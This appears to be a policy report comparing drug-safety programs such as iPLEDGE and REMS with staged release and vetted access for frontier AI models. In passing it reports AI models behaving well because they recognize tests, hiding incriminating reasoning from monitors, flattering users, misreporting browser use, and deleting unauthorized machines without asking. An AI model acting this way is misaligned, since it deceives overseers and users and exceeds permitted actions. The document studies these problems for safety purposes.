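Some drug-trial practices are worth copying whatever the source of harm, such as writing the stopping rule before the first user gets access. EMA's rule of stopping after one serious reaction leaves little to argue about later, when the company has customers waiting and a launch date. An AI developer could commit to halting expansion if, for example, an agent acts outside its permissions and the developer's monitoring misses it. The developer could also copy EMA's rule on timing, so that staff can extend a review on their own authority but need outside approval to shorten one.

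The gap between stages has to be longer than the time it takes to notice harm. In the London trial, volunteers received the drug ten minutes apart, too close together to reveal a reaction that took an hour to appear. A week between groups of AI users would also be too short if the company needs a month to read its logs, or if intruders typically stay hidden for several months.

Animal tests also show how pre-release evaluations can mislead. The monkeys that took TGN1412 looked healthy because some of their immune cells lacked the drug's target. Similarly, a model may behave well in a test only because it recognizes the test. In both cases, more tests of the same kind would only make people more confident in the wrong answer. Before relying on a clean result, testers should check that their test can detect the problem, for example by running it on a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

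Experience with accelerated approval suggests setting the terms for follow-up studies while the developer is still seeking approval. If a company promises to study misuse after a release, the study should have a deadline and already be running when the wider group gets access. People who did not approve the release should decide whether to continue it, because the FDA's own reviewers were slow to doubt Vioxx.

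## What restricted-distribution drug programs teach

Clinical trials determine whether a drug can go on sale, while a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) can restrict its use for many years afterwards. REMS programs are therefore a closer match than clinical trials for lasting restrictions such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber.

Thalidomide is the best-known drug sold under restrictions of this kind. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, pregnant women in dozens of countries took it as a sedative or for morning sickness, and thousands of their babies were born with missing or shortened limbs. The FDA had kept it off the American market. In 1998 the agency approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, on the condition that its maker, Celgene, register every doctor, pharmacy and patient, and that women who could become pregnant use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.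 Doctors have since used the drug widely against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

### What the strictest programs require

Congress turned such arrangements into a general power in 2007. The FDA can now require a manufacturer to run a REMS for a drug whose risks might otherwise outweigh its benefits. The mildest kind is a leaflet for patients. The strictest kind includes what the law calls "elements to assure safe use." HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* (2013), a review by the US health department's watchdog, lists six of them:

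- Doctors who prescribe the drug need particular training, experience or certification.
- Pharmacies and others who dispense it need certification.
- Patients can get it only in certain places, such as hospitals.
- Patients can get it only with evidence that they can use it safely, such as a laboratory result.
- Someone monitors each patient during treatment.
- Each patient joins a registry.

The FDA can impose these elements only if it would otherwise reject the drug or withdraw it from the market. Each must address a specific serious risk named on the drug's label, without unduly limiting patients' access. The manufacturer designs and runs the program and reports on how well it works, and the FDA reviews the reports. In May 2023, 63 drugs or drug classes had a REMS, and 59 of those programs included strict elements, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation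 and mitigation strategy programs*.

### One prescription for isotretinoin

The largest program, iPLEDGE, covers isotretinoin, a severe acne treatment formerly sold as Accutane. Even brief use during pregnancy can cause life-threatening birth defects. More than 20,000 doctors and 50,000 pharmacies take part, and over 300,000 new patients enroll each year, according to FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023).

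Suppose a 24-year-old woman sees a dermatologist about severe acne. Under the rules in force in early 2023, the dermatologist must already have read a guide, signed an enrollment form and renewed the certification within the past year. The dermatologist arranges a first pregnancy test, explains the risks, and enrolls her with a form they both sign. She then spends a month using two forms of contraception or commits to abstinence.

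At least 19 days after the first pregnancy test, the patient takes a second one at a certified laboratory. The dermatologist enters the result and her contraceptive methods into the iPLEDGE computer system. She logs in separately to enter her methods and answer questions about the risks. If her main method doesn't match the one the dermatologist entered, the system won't authorize the prescription.

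She then has seven days from the second test to collect her capsules. The pharmacist has to get an authorization number from iPLEDGE before handing them over, and can give her at most 30 days' supply. She repeats the test, the counseling and the questions every month. A course usually lasts 15 to 20 weeks, and she should take two more tests, one when it ends and one 30 days later.

The rules became this strict because looser ones had failed. Under a program that began in 1988 and relied mainly on education and reminders, 36 percent of women of childbearing age had no pregnancy test before treatment. From 2001, doctors put a yellow sticker on each prescription to confirm they had done the counseling and testing. Well over 90 percent of prescriptions had the sticker, but about 9 percent of the women who reported getting a sticker said they hadn't had a test. iPLEDGE replaced the sticker with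 a record the pharmacist must check.

### Pregnancies under iPLEDGE

The manufacturers recorded 182 to 189 pregnancies in each of five reporting periods from March 2017 to December 2021, a little under one for every 1,000 women who received isotretinoin. In each period, the second test also detected 20 to 48 pregnancies before the women had taken any of the drug.

The FDA concluded that iPLEDGE was meeting its goal of preventing fetal exposure. That conclusion is generous, given that well over 150 exposed pregnancies occurred in every period. Nobody can say how many exposed pregnancies the program prevented, because there was no comparison group, and officials and manufacturers had no good figures from before it began.

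The pharmacy check worked extremely well, with pharmacists dispensing the drug without authorization at most twice in every 10,000 prescriptions. Most of the failures happened at home. When the manufacturers asked women how they had become pregnant, they usually said that they hadn't used two methods of contraception, hadn't managed to abstain, or had used contraception that failed. These answers are incomplete, since only 59 of the 184 women who became pregnant in the last period agreed to an interview.

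Patients also followed the rules much less once they no longer had to follow them to get the drug. About 80 percent of those who finished treatment in the last period studied skipped the final pregnancy tests, although the drug can still harm a fetus for a month after the last dose.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the program accepted home pregnancy tests, and at one large institution 14 of 89 patients who used them falsified a result by sending in stock photographs, reusing an old picture or editing one. The total number of pregnancies stayed about the same, so requiring laboratory tests may have added little protection, but the FDA doesn't know how many women used home tests. It now lets doctors accept home tests during and after treatment, but patients must still take their pre-treatment tests in a medical setting.

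In 2011, the chair of an FDA advisory meeting suggested that iPLEDGE might have "maximized our ability to control people," and that some failures were inevitable unless the agency banned isotretinoin. The later figures support this view. Another pharmacy rule would prevent almost none of the pregnancies that result from failed contraception.

### Programs that failed to meet their goals

iPLEDGE is one of the better-documented programs. When the HHS Office of Inspector General examined the FDA's reviews of 49 REMS, it found that the agency had judged 7 to be meeting all their goals and 21 to be falling short. The FDA couldn't tell for 17 more and had recorded no overall judgment on the other 4. Only 1 of the 19 programs with strict elements was meeting all its goals.

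The other 18 may still have protected some patients. The most common shortcoming was that patients or doctors didn't know enough about the risks, and the FDA had often relied on surveys that were too small or badly designed to settle the question. Nearly half of the manufacturers' reports also lacked information the FDA had requested, and the agency couldn't punish them for leaving it out. Of 22 weaknesses the FDA had noted in earlier reports, 19 remained in the next ones. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the FDA seek power to enforce its requests, and closed that recommendation in March 2025, twelve years later.

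The program for fast-acting fentanyl shows what can happen when a regulator does get good data. These tablets, lozenges and sprays treat sudden bursts of cancer pain in patients who already take opioids around the clock. In people who don't, even one dose can stop breathing. From 2012, doctors, pharmacists and patients had to confirm that they understood this risk before they could prescribe, dispense or use the drug.

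*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) draws on 4,877 pages of FDA documents about the program, obtained through a freedom of information request. In surveys, nearly nine in ten doctors knew that patients without opioid tolerance shouldn't get the drug. But insurance claims showed that 12,916 of the 25,322 patients who received it (51 percent) had no recent opioid prescription large enough to make them tolerant.

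The manufacturers' plan for doctors who broke the rules listed prescribing to a patient without tolerance as a violation and allowed penalties up to removal from the program. Yet the manufacturers reported no such prescriptions and no doctors removed for inappropriate prescribing. They looked for violations mainly in call-center reports and the program's own records, and they had little commercial reason to look harder, because every doctor they removed would have been a lost customer.

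The FDA weakened one safeguard early on, after manufacturers and doctors complained that it restricted clinical judgment. The agency dropped a statement in which the doctor confirmed, "My patient is opioid tolerant," and instead had doctors confirm that they understood what opioid tolerance meant. A doctor could truthfully sign the new statement while prescribing to a patient who was not opioid tolerant.

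The manufacturers submitted the 51 percent figure in December 2015. The FDA asked for more detailed analysis and concluded two years later that the program wasn't meeting its overall goal. The FDA had some reason for caution, because nobody had validated the method of identifying tolerant patients and claims data can miss opioids bought with cash. But even if the method was wrong about half of the 12,916 patients, more than 6,000 people had received a drug that could have killed them.

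The program seems to have had little lasting effect on the amount prescribed, either. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) found only a temporary fall in prescriptions under Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate* reported that prescriptions were back near their earlier level by the end of 2014.

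### Restrictions that cost too much

Restrictions can also hurt patients, as one iPLEDGE rule did by delaying treatment. A woman who missed the seven-day window for her first prescription had to wait at least 19 days after her last pregnancy test before taking another. From March 2017 on, this rule delayed 173,311 courses of treatment and caught 12 pregnancies, or about one for every 14,400 delays. Each of those 12 matters a great deal, but an immediate repeat test might have caught some of them with much less disruption.

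The FDA told the manufacturers to drop the waiting period in November 2023. It approved the change in February 2026, to take effect 180 days later, according to *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, the FDA's page of dated updates. The rule stayed in the program for more than two and a half years after the agency decided that patients would be safe without it.

A computer failure did damage much faster. The company that had supported iPLEDGE's main operations decided to stop, so the manufacturers moved everyone's records to a new system in December 2021, but the records didn't merge properly. Many doctors, pharmacists and patients couldn't log in without help from a call center with long waits, and many patients had their treatment interrupted. The FDA proposed two temporary solutions, but the manufacturers said they couldn't introduce either quickly. A month after the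 launch, they reported that most users had access again, though the FDA warned that much work remained.

Anthropic's customers similarly lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026, when the company shut it down because it couldn't check everyone's nationality. Whoever controls access centrally should decide in advance what happens if the checks stop working. For example, existing users with clean records could keep access for 30 days while new applicants wait.

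In 2025, the FDA ended the entire REMS for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug often given to people whom other drugs haven't helped. Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of white blood cells that leaves patients open to fatal infections. The REMS required doctors to report the results of regular blood tests before a pharmacy could dispense the drug, so a patient whose test was normal could still go without it because of missing paperwork.

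The FDA announced in February that it would no longer expect anyone to take part in the clozapine REMS, a decision that Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025) described as the result of a long advocacy effort. The program formally ended in June. In its notice, FDA (2025) acknowledged that the risk of neutropenia remained but warned that the program might prevent access to treatment. The agency removed the rule that withheld the drug when a report was missing, but doctors should still order the blood tests, and the label still carries the warning.

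This judgment is harder to check than the one about the waiting period. Medical records show infections, but they rarely show that a patient never started clozapine because the doctor wanted to avoid the paperwork. The FDA was probably right, because the blood test protects a patient whether or not the doctor reports it to a central system.

### Samples withheld from competitors

Some brand-name drug companies used these programs to keep cheaper generic drugs off the market. A company that wants to sell a generic has to compare it with the original, so it needs samples, which it can normally buy from a wholesaler. When a REMS restricted distribution, some brand-name companies cited the program as a reason to refuse to sell samples.

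The 2007 law already prohibited companies from using strict elements to block generic drugs, but it provided no way to enforce this, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA tried writing letters to confirm that a generic company's safety plan was as good as the REMS, but some generic companies reported that the refusals still continued (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Their main remaining option was an antitrust lawsuit, which was expensive and hard to win.

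The CREATES Act, which became law in December 2019, lets a generic company sue a brand-name company for samples on commercially reasonable terms. If the generic company wins, the court orders the sale and can add legal fees and a large monetary award. For a drug with strict safety restrictions, the generic company must first get the FDA's authorization, so the regulator judges safety instead of the brand-name company. Pink Sheet's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline* reported that the FDA had issued 60 such authorizations and refused two. Teva filed the first lawsuit under the act, against Amicus, over a drug for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. It dropped the case once Amicus agreed to supply the drug.

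AI developers could face similar suspicions when they refuse access to a start-up or an independent tester. An outside body could review the applicant's security plan and, if it approved, require the developer to grant access by a deadline. This would work better for safety researchers than for rival developers. The law encourages generic companies to copy a drug once its patents expire, but an AI developer has a legitimate reason to stop a rival from training on its model's answers.

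### Comparing the elements

Vetted access to AI models has a rough equivalent for each of the six elements in a REMS.

| Element | Drug program | Vetted AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Certified prescriber | Doctor studies the risks, signs a form and renews every year | User passes an identity check and signs legal statements |
| Certified dispenser | Pharmacist gets authorization for each supply | Developer usually provides the model itself |
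| Approved setting | Some drugs are available only in hospitals or equipped clinics | OpenAI recommends isolated environments for its least restricted models |
| Evidence of safe use | Laboratory result before each supply | User confirms having permission to test a system |
| Monitoring | Monthly visits and tests | Developer checks requests and keeps records of them |
| Registry | Manufacturers record patients and pregnancies | Developer records accounts and violations |

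The comparison between drug programs and AI access is weakest on evidence of safe use. iPLEDGE requires a new test result every month, while an AI developer often has to take a security worker's word that a client agreed to an attack on its systems, which is closer to how the yellow sticker worked. A developer could borrow iPLEDGE's rule that two people's answers must match by asking the client to confirm the target and dates separately. This would be too slow for routine work but reasonable before a simulated attack on a power grid.

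A developer also has no independent pharmacist who can refuse to dispense, so there is one less check on its judgment. But it has much better information than a drug company. Fentanyl manufacturers needed insurance claims to find out who was getting their product, and isotretinoin manufacturers rely on voluntary interviews to learn what went wrong. The developer of a hosted model can examine users' requests directly. It therefore has less excuse for judging its program by how well users understand the rules, and it could publish how many violations it found and how many users it removed.

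### Where the comparison breaks

Because a patient uses up a drug, limiting each supply to 30 days limits the harm one prescription can do, although even iPLEDGE recorded between one and eight pregnancies per period among women who had taken leftover capsules. A working attack on software doesn't run out, and its author can copy it for others. Monthly checks would give much less protection against someone who needs the model for only an afternoon.

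Most drug harms fall on the patient. Isotretinoin is a partial exception because it harms the fetus, but the woman taking it usually has strong reasons of her own to avoid that. Fentanyl is more like AI misuse because people can sell it to others. Still, drug programs mostly deal with people who want to stay safe and sometimes make mistakes or cut corners. If 14 of 89 acne patients would fake a pregnancy test, a developer should expect much more determined deception from someone who wants to attack strangers.

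The same failure rate can also mean very different amounts of harm. In iPLEDGE, each failure means one affected pregnancy, whereas one malicious user approved for a hacking model could break into many organizations. An AI program might therefore need a far lower failure rate than iPLEDGE has ever achieved.

Wrongly refusing someone access can also do more harm with a frontier model than with a drug. Denying an acne patient isotretinoin mostly harms that patient, but if a developer denies model access to a regional hospital's only security team, thousands of patients could be affected.

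## What can be learned from tests and from limited release

A developer's choice of first users limits what it can learn from a limited release. Releasing a model to forty banks will teach the developer a great deal about banking software but nothing about how a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot. Testers can try any request, including ones no honest customer would make, but they have to invent the situation around it. Whether testing or limited release gives better evidence depends on the source of the harm.

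### Misuse, accidents and unprompted action

Tests provide better evidence about misuse than limited release does. A tester can ask for help with a nerve agent in many different ways, with the safeguards on or off, and nobody gets hurt. Vetted users almost never make such requests, and a criminal who got through the vetting would try to look like the other users.

Testers can only try the kinds of misuse they have thought of. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call the methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for frontier models, whose abilities depend on their instructions, tools and surrounding software. They add that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A limited release helps a little, because honest security workers may find that a model can do something nobody tested.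 The developer then learns what a criminal could do with the model, but not how many criminals would try.

Real use is usually better evidence about accidents than testing is, because accidents often depend on details that a tester would leave out, such as two files with the same name or an instruction that someone forgot to update. But vetted users may be unusually careful. A security firm may run the model on an isolated machine with backups, while a dentist's office may give it the only copy of its patient records, where the same fault would do much more harm. Vetted users may also give the model harder jobs, which brings out some faults sooner, so their accident rate could be higher or lower than the public's.

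Neither tests nor limited release provides very good evidence about unprompted actions. In a test, a model may behave well because it recognizes the test. In a limited release, the model does real work, but somebody has to notice what it did. A customer who asked for a program may check that it runs without reading the 300 steps the model took to write it. The developer can have a monitor read those steps, but this kind of monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning.

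### What 100,000 clean uses show

If a limited release produces 100,000 independent uses without a serious event, the developer can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three from drug trials, that the true rate is no more than about 3 in 100,000. At that upper limit, a billion uses would produce about 30,000 serious events. To lower the limit to 3 in a billion, the developer would need a billion uses without a serious event, which is more than a limited release would normally produce.

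The rule of three also assumes that somebody would notice a single event. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehavior. They assumed that their audit would reliably find a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, they needed about 700,000 conversations to support a limit of 2.9 in 100,000. The rule of three gives roughly the same limit with 100,000 conversations.

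Uses in a small release are also rarely independent. About 20 customers took part in the first preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose each used it 5,000 times. If a fault depends on how a customer sets up the model, such as which passwords it can access, then either all of that customer's uses carry the risk or none do. The developer therefore has 20 independent observations rather than 100,000. Even if all 20 setups are safe, as many as one in seven customers in a wider release could have a dangerous one.

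Vetting does more damage to the estimate, because it can remove the uses that cause harm. If, hypothetically, one public use in 10,000 were an attempted crime and the model gave real help with half of them, a billion public uses would include 50,000 crimes committed with the model's help, well above the supposed limit of 30,000. A developer that had vetted its first users perfectly would have seen none of these attempts among the 100,000 clean uses, so the limit applies only to people like those first users.

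### Choosing the first users

A developer should choose its first users based on what it wants to learn. A random 1 percent of customers is the best sample for measuring accidents, because the result applies to the other 99 percent. But a random sample will include a few people with bad intentions, so it only suits abilities that one person can't use to do much damage. Vetted experts are a safer choice for a dangerous ability, and they are good at finding things that testers missed. Hired attackers can attempt the misuse that vetted users don't, but they can't show how common that misuse will be.

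If the first users include every important group, but in different proportions from later users, the developer can correct for the difference. Suppose beginners have an accident once in 1,000 uses and experts once in 10,000. If beginners account for 10 percent of uses in the first stage, the overall rate is 19 in 100,000. If they account for 60 percent after general release, the rate more than triples to 64 in 100,000, although the model is the same. The developer could predict this rise if it had recorded the two groups separately, but not if it had kept only the total.

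No correction works for a group that was never there. Project Glasswing, for example, had few beginners to count.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Counting how many test requests get a dangerous answer leaves out how likely the others were to get one. Two requests may both fail in testing, although one would work once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, used such differences to forecast model failures that had not yet happened.

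One study first estimated each request's "elicitation probability," the chance that it produces the dangerous output on any one try. Most of the danger often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so the study examined how those probabilities rise as the number of requests grows.

Let *p* be a request's elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues converted it into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Let *S* be the share of requests that score above *ψ*. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that among the highest scores ln *S* often follows a nearly straight line:

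ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*

The riskiest of *n* requests should score near the level that one request in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives

*ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

The researchers found *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in a small test. They then extended the line to larger values of *n*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test request in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.7. The line then rises by 0.3 with each tenfold increase in requests, so the forecast for 100,000 requests is −1.1. Converted back into probabilities, these scores mean that the riskiest of 1,000 requests works about 0.4 percent of the time and the riskiest of 100,000 works about 5 percent of the time.

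For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude write 100,000 requests for instructions to make it. Using no more than 1,000 of these requests, they forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time. But some of the researchers' errors were very large, and their average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50.

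They also tested unprompted behavior by giving Claude 100,000 sets of background instructions and asking multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Predictions of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 points on questions where the small test had found no probability above one half. These results are encouraging, but a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does with access to real computers.

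Estimating tiny probabilities by repeating each request takes many samples, so for most of the misuse tests Jones and colleagues measured the chance of one particular sentence, although a model can phrase dangerous instructions in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of a harmful answer in any wording. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then sampled answers from this unsafe version. To correct for the alteration, they counted an answer for less the more the alteration had raised its probability, so an answer that had become 1,000 times as likely counted as a thousandth of an answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, but it requires access to the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have.

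The same study shows that asking a model once is a poor test of whether it will give a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when the researchers made each request once. When they made each request 10,000 times, 74 percent got at least one harmful answer. An ordinary paraphrase of one request also raised the chance of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

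A more serious weakness is that the forecasts depend on later requests resembling the tested ones. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They forecast how likely each model was to begin its reply with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models.

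A rare kind of request can cause this error. In another of their experiments, 0.32 percent of the prompts came from an especially effective type of attack. A test of 44 prompts usually included none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually included at least one, so a line fitted to the test scores gave too low a forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum responded by training the model until its failures followed the line more closely. In that experiment, the training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made the model safer. They have only tried it on models much smaller than frontier ones.

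Outsiders can estimate how often a model shows a rare behavior without access to its weights, if they choose the prompts themselves. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave extremely long answers. But their prompts were random strings of word fragments, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

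Forecasts like these suit a staged release better than a single decision before launch. After each stage, the developer can forecast the worst behavior it will see in a group of users ten times larger, admit that group, and compare the forecast with what happens. If the forecast was too low, the developer should stop widening access until it knows why. The forecast is least reliable when access moves from vetted users to the public, because the kind of requests changes as well as their number.

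### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All these methods require someone to decide what counts as a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without any release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

OpenAI checked the update with both prepared tests and a limited release. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the prepared tests generally looked good. A small number of ordinary users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares people's reactions to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the quantitative results instead.

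The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users found that the model praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

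A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped. OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so more users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. Training had the same problem, because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

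A small trial with ordinary users missed the problem, and OpenAI then released the update to everyone. Advocates of limited release can point out that real use revealed the problem within days, and that OpenAI could withdraw the update because it hosted the model. But a limited release should reveal such a problem before the update reaches everyone.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over it even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would give feedback before launch. The alpha phase may help, but the volunteers are probably not the people most at risk from a chatbot that encourages delusions.

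### Checking predictions against real use

OpenAI has since built a test from real conversations. Williams and colleagues take conversations that people had with an older model, remove one of its replies, and have an unreleased model write a new one. An automated grader counts how often the new replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about the use of tools. These rates serve as a forecast, which the researchers check after release by running the same grader on real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026.

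The researchers compared this replay with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They looked at 13 cases where the real rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of them.

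| Content and update | Real rate per 100,000 replies | Replay, per 100,000 | Failures on difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 11.4 to 38.0 | 12.2 to 20.2 | 11.7% to 15.9% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 to 19.7 | 26.1 to 14.3 | 1.8% to 4.1% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 to 88.7 | 56.2 to 37.8 | 6.6% to 3.9% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 to 4.6 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0% to 0% |

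A developer that relied on the difficult prompts would have expected the new model to be worse on violent wrongdoing, but the real rate fell by almost half. For sexual content, both methods predicted the wrong direction of change.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate on average than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and that assumption gave the better forecast in 9 of the 20 categories. Replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially. The researchers revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results.

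A few forecasts were badly wrong. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which they call "calculator hacking," in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay system and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. For emotional reliance, a category close to the GPT-4o problem, they predicted 10.6 and the actual rate was 32.1.

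Replay also depends on which conversations the developer can use. The study left out business accounts, API customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A careful criminal could easily be in one of those groups. The method can't measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, either. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

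In the same study, for the median category, the rate of misbehavior varied more while a single model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this variation, but a developer that runs a two-week limited release and sees a slightly lower rate than before may still have learned very little about its new model.

Agents are harder to replay because they change things. An unreleased model that repeats an old task could delete real files, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. The imitation improved until a third model, shown a real run and an imitated one, could pick the real one no better than chance. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a problem found this way. A user had authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it chose three others without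 asking and stopped the work running on them.

OpenAI reported that in a similar simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is probably better behaved, but its reasoning was also less revealing, so the monitor may have missed more.

### A worked decision

A check is worth more if it catches more of the harmful models. In an invented example, a new model has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. Releasing it broadly is worth 10 if it is safe and −100 if it is harmful, and withholding it is worth 0.

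The developer can run a test that catches 60 percent of harmful models but also rejects 10 percent of safe ones. It can also start with a small release stage, in which a harmful model does 5 percent of its full damage of 100 and the developer catches the problem 80 percent of the time. If the model is safe, the delay from this stage causes a loss of 1. If it is harmful, the average loss is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24.

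| Policy | Safe model | Harmful model | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no check | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 lost | −1 |
| Test only | 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 | 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 lost | 4.1 |
| Stage only | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 lost | 5.7 |
| Test, then stage | 0.9 × 0.9 × 9 = 7.3 | 0.1 × 0.4 × 24 = 1.0 lost | 6.3 |

Using both the test and the stage is best if their errors are independent. But if every harmful model the stage misses would also have passed the test, the combination is worth 5.2, less than the stage alone, because the test mostly rejects harmful models that the stage would have caught anyway. A model that behaves well whenever it detects oversight could cause this overlap.

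The result also depends heavily on who gets access during the stage. If vetted users reveal only 10 percent of harmful models, the stage alone is worth about −1, no better than releasing the model with no check. Adding this stage to the test lowers the value from 4.1 to 3.7, because the delay loses more value than the few extra catches save. To be worth the delay, the stage would have to catch at least 21 percent of the harmful models that pass the test.

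The example assumes that a small stage limits the damage, which is false if one user can cause all the damage. It also assumes a fairly modest disaster. If a harmful release causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, even the test and the original stage together are worth −2.3, and the developer should withhold the model.

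## How access restrictions fail

A limited release can fail to protect people in four ways. Outsiders can gain access without permission, the developer can approve someone it should have refused, and users of the public version can get around its safeguards. Even a restriction that nobody breaks achieves little if attackers can get the same ability from another company. A developer needs to know which failure has occurred, because stricter identity checks won't keep out someone who never applied, and a better filter won't help once a rival has published the weights of a model with the same ability.

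### The forum that reached Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and its short list of approved users on April 7, 2026. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model the same day and kept using it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published two weeks later.

The forum was a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, partly with bots that search unsecured websites. One member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group also knew from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works with several AI developers, how Anthropic formatted the online locations of its models. The members used this format to guess where Mythos Preview was. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by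 Unauthorized Users* quotes these details from Bloomberg's report.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one outside vendor's systems. It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that vendor or affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The trade site VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had lost access, or whether anyone had used the model's hacking abilities. All other details come from Bloomberg, which saw screenshots and a live demonstration but got most of its account from one unnamed person.

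That person said the group was only curious about new models, and that its members had avoided security prompts and built simple websites instead so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. They also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation. Inblix's *US government suspects China-linked group accessed powerful AI model* (2026), a summary of a story in The Verge, reports that the group lost access after two weeks. Counting from April 7, that would be April 21, the day Bloomberg published, so Anthropic may have learned about the group from the press. TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, a copy of another Verge article, credits a reporter with uncovering the breach.

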